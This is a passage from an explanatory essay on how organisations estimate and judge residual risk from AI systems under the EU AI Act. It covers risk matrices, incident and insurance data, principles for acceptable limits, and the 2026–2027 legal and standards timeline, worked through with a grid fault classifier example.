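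|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| B | 1 in 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 in 20 | 100 | 5 |
| D | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |

A regulator that intervenes above 0.8 expected harms a year would regulate A, B and C but not D, even though D could injure a whole city.

Under a severity-first approach, the regulator looks at severity before it spends money on estimating probabilities. Suppose it excludes every system that could harm fewer than 50 people at once, then applies the limit of 0.8 to the rest. It would regulate A and C but not B. If it instead began by excluding every event less likely than 1 in 100, it would regulate B and C but not A. System D still falls below the limit in both cases, so the regulator would regulate it only under a rule that some outcomes are too severe to accept, whatever their probability.

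Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a severity-first approach because some of its rules work that way. For example, it bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, in public places. Neither the ban nor its exceptions depend on an estimate of how probable the harm is. The Act's list of high-risk uses also starts from how serious the effects could be, and only afterwards may a provider argue that its own system poses no significant risk.

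They also weigh benefits against harms. For instance, the Act bans employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The harm to the worker may be the same in both cases, so expected risk alone cannot explain the exception.

This account of how the Act sorts systems into classes is convincing, but assessing severity first can miss the accumulating harms that Gasiola and colleagues themselves describe. An assessor who judges the severity of each social media post separately would exclude the platform before considering the combined harm of its posts. Gasiola and colleagues also say little about how a provider should judge the risk that remains in a high-risk system after safeguards. A provider could report both the expected harm and the worst plausible event, since either can look acceptable when the other does not.

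### Several hazards, one failure

If drift, poor coverage and low robustness all contribute to one missed fault, a team that adds up a separate risk for each hazard will count that fault three times.

Broader catalogues have the same problem. Jackson and colleagues note that many entries overlap in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large collection of potential and observed AI risks.

Even a careful investigation may not yield a single figure for each hazard. Suppose an engineer reviews 100 missed faults and finds that drift contributed to 70 and poor coverage to 70. These add up to 140 because 40 of the faults involved both causes. The number of misses that fixing either one would prevent depends on how the two worked together in those 40 cases.

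| Repair | Misses prevented if either cause was enough | Misses prevented if both causes were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for drift only | 30 | 70 |
| Improve coverage only | 30 | 70 |
| Do both | 100 | 100 |

The separate benefits add up to 60 or 140, not 100. The engineer could find out which column applies by correcting the 40 recordings for drift and rerunning the classifier on them.

Adding the risks is reasonable when the failures are separate, and the total can be large even if each hazard passes its own limit. If 50 hazards each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a death in a year, each passes a limit of 1 in 500, but the chance of at least one death is about 5 per cent. It therefore makes sense that the Act requires providers to judge the overall residual risk as well as the risk from each hazard. It is safest to estimate the total from how often each harm happens, whatever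 the cause, and to use the breakdown by hazard only to decide what to repair.

### How a risk matrix can mislead

A risk matrix is a grid that turns a likelihood level and a severity level into a rating. Many organisations use one because it needs no exact estimates. In a simple version, likelihood is level 1 below 1 per cent a year, level 2 from 1 to 10 per cent, and level 3 above that. Severity is level 1 for a loss below €100,000, level 2 from €100,000 to €1 million, and level 3 above that. The rating is the product of the two levels.

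| Risk | Chance per year | Loss | Score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9% | €900,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 | €81,000 |
| X after a safeguard | 4.5% | €900,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 | €40,500 |
| Y | 11% | €110,000 | 3 × 2 = 6 | €12,100 |
| Y after a safeguard | 9.9% | €110,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 | €10,890 |

Y scores higher than X, although its expected loss is less than a sixth of X's. A safeguard that saves €40,500 a year leaves X's score unchanged, while one that saves €1,210 cuts Y's score by a third, so a manager who chose between them by their effect on the scores would choose the wrong one.

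The score also depends on how finely a team divides the risk. If the team lists X as ten separate causes, each with a 0.9 per cent chance, every entry scores 1 × 2 = 2. The assessment now shows ten low risks instead of one medium risk, but the expected loss is about the same. This gives a provider another way to game the assessment, and an honest team could get the same result accidentally by being thorough.

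Narrower bands make these errors smaller but do not remove them. Murphy and Matthews's formula, which multiplies ratings on a five-point scale, has the same problem. A matrix can still help a group that has almost no data decide what to discuss first. If the members also write down the estimates behind each level, someone can later calculate the expected losses directly.

### What incident records and insurance reveal about severity

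Organisations often estimate severity from past incidents. The draft European standard in *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, repeats the Act's definition of a serious incident with small changes. The definition covers death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. These categories have no common unit. A collection of serious incidents also doesn't show small harms, near misses or how often people used the systems without harm.

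Average severity is hard to estimate because a few large losses can dominate the total. Suppose a company has recorded 20 incidents, of which 19 cost €10,000 each and one cost €2 million. The average is €109,500, but without the large loss it would be €10,000. A company that has never had a large loss may therefore underestimate its average severity about tenfold, even if its arithmetic is correct.

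Incomplete reporting also distorts the figures. If customers reported the large incident but only a third of the small ones, there were 57 small incidents. The true average is then about €44,000, and the true total is €2.57 million instead of the recorded €2.19 million. The company's record therefore overstates the average harm per incident and understates the total harm.

Insurers have to put a price on such losses. Some, including the reinsurer Munich Re, sell cover for AI systems that underperform. In these policies, "underperformance" normally means an agreed measure has crossed an agreed threshold, and "loss" means money that the policyholder loses or owes. Neither word necessarily refers to harm to the public.

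For example, a policy might pay the supplier of the grid classifier €200,000 if the classifier misses more than 12 per cent of staged faults in a year. Suppose the annual premium is €30,000. If the insurer keeps a fifth of this for expenses, profit and uncertainty, it expects to pay out €24,000 a year on average, which implies a 12 per cent chance of a claim. If it keeps three fifths, the chance is only 6 per cent. Outsiders seldom know how much the insurer keeps, so the premium gives them only a rough idea of the probability of a claim.

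The premium also doesn't directly measure fire risk, because the payment is the same whether the missed faults start a fire that destroys a village or go unnoticed. An insurer may charge more because hundreds of its customers use the same model and could all claim after one bad update, even if each customer's own risk is low.

Insurance is most useful here as a source of evidence. Before selling a policy, an insurer needs a precise measure, a threshold and a test that both it and the customer accept. Afterwards, it collects claims from many customers. If insurers published claim rates and the number of systems covered, risk modellers could use that data to check their estimates of failure rates.

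### Four ways to choose a limit

Once an organisation has an estimate, it needs a benchmark to compare it with. Betschinske and colleagues list the main principles in ISO 21448 and note that all of them require one. The standard's example for automatic braking uses human rear-end collisions as the benchmark.

One principle is that a new system must cause no more harm overall than a comparable one already in use. French engineers call this *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), or GAMAB.

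**Positive risk balance.** The system must prevent more harm than it causes.

The principle of **minimum endogenous mortality** limits how much one technical system may add to any person's risk of death. It starts from the death rate of children between about 5 and 15, the lowest of any age group. Railway engineers usually put this rate at 2 in 10,000 a year and commonly allow one system to add a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

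**As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).** The organisation must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than it is worth.

The invented grid district shows how these can conflict. With the classifier and patrols, it has 0.01 serious fires a year. Suppose it had 0.03 with patrols and the older protection, and that a serious fire kills 0.2 people on average. False alarms now cause 20 power cuts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone who depends on medical equipment at home. Of the district's 10,000 residents, only the 40 who live beside the forest are in danger from the fires.

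| Principle | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as before | 0.004 deaths a year now, 0.006 before | Acceptable |
| Positive risk balance | Prevents 0.004 deaths a year, causes 0.002 | Acceptable |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 5 in 100,000 a year for each forest resident | Five times the limit |
| ALARP | A second protection device would save €200,000 a year and cost €50,000 | Not acceptable until the utility installs it |

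The ALARP calculation assumes that a serious fire costs €30 million, including a value for the lives lost, and that the second device reduces the frequency from one fire in 100 years to one in about 300. The utility therefore has to put a price on life, which the other three principles do not require.

The mortality calculation treats the power line and its protection as one system. The risk of death averaged over all 10,000 residents is 4 in 10 million a year, far below the limit. The figure for the forest residents is much higher because so few people are exposed to the danger. Betschinske and colleagues similarly distinguish macroscopic risk, the average risk to society, from microscopic risk, the risk in a single situation. They say a safety assessment has to consider both.

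A positive balance can also hide a transfer of risk. The classifier protects people beside the forest but endangers people on ventilators in the town, who gain nothing from it. The utility could give them backup batteries, which would reduce this unfairness and improve the balance.

Comparison with the existing system is the easiest test to pass when that system is poor. If the older protection had allowed 0.3 fires a year, the utility could have installed a much worse classifier and still claimed an improvement. The test becomes stricter over time if each new system has to match the last one.

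Betschinske and colleagues know of only one other principle, "effectively no fleet incidents". Taken literally, it makes the permitted incident rate depend on the size of the fleet. If engineers read it as at most a 5 per cent chance of an incident during the fleet's lifetime, a fleet that will drive 200 million kilometres may have about one incident per 4 billion kilometres. A fleet 100 times as large must be 100 times as safe per kilometre, even though the larger fleet does not make each journey more dangerous for its passengers.

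None of these principles is enough alone. The utility could reasonably require the classifier to be at least as good as the older protection, set a maximum risk for the most exposed residents, and then look for further safeguards worth their cost. It should choose these rules before it sees the results, because afterwards it could always find a rule that its system meets.

### The legal position in December 2026

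The Act's duty to judge residual risk does not apply yet. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) says the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the postponement covers the part of the Act that contains Article 9, on risk management. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

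The delay comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July and gives late technical standards as one reason for the changes. It also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which matters for a system such as the grid classifier. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists safety components of critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. The amended definition covers systems that their providers intend to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not those meant only to assist users or make a service more efficient.

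A supplier that sells the classifier to prevent wildfires would therefore probably have a high-risk system, while one that sells the same software to help crews find faults faster might argue that its system is not high-risk. The Act limits this argument because the intended purpose includes what the provider says in its instructions, advertisements and technical documents. A supplier that advertises fire prevention could not easily tell the regulator that the system has a different purpose.

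Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in the Official Journal, providers that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. The standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of these standards, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC sent it out for comment in May 2026, and according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German consultation closed on 11 November. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, gives a planned publication date of 30 March 2027, about eight months before the Annex III duties begin. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets AI standards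 skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. The committee would then deal with comments in the next version, so a provider might have to work with a known weakness in the standard until then.

The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It has separate procedures for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, and an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights. Two suppliers of a fault classifier could follow the same procedure, yet one could accept a serious fire every 50 years and the other only one every 500 years.

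Leaving the level open is understandable in a standard that has to cover both exam scoring and power grids, but it gives providers much of the freedom that worries Gasiola and colleagues, unless regulators or standards for particular industries set limits. The people who write the standards will influence how much freedom remains, and outsiders have limited insight into their work. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the drafting of standards more open.
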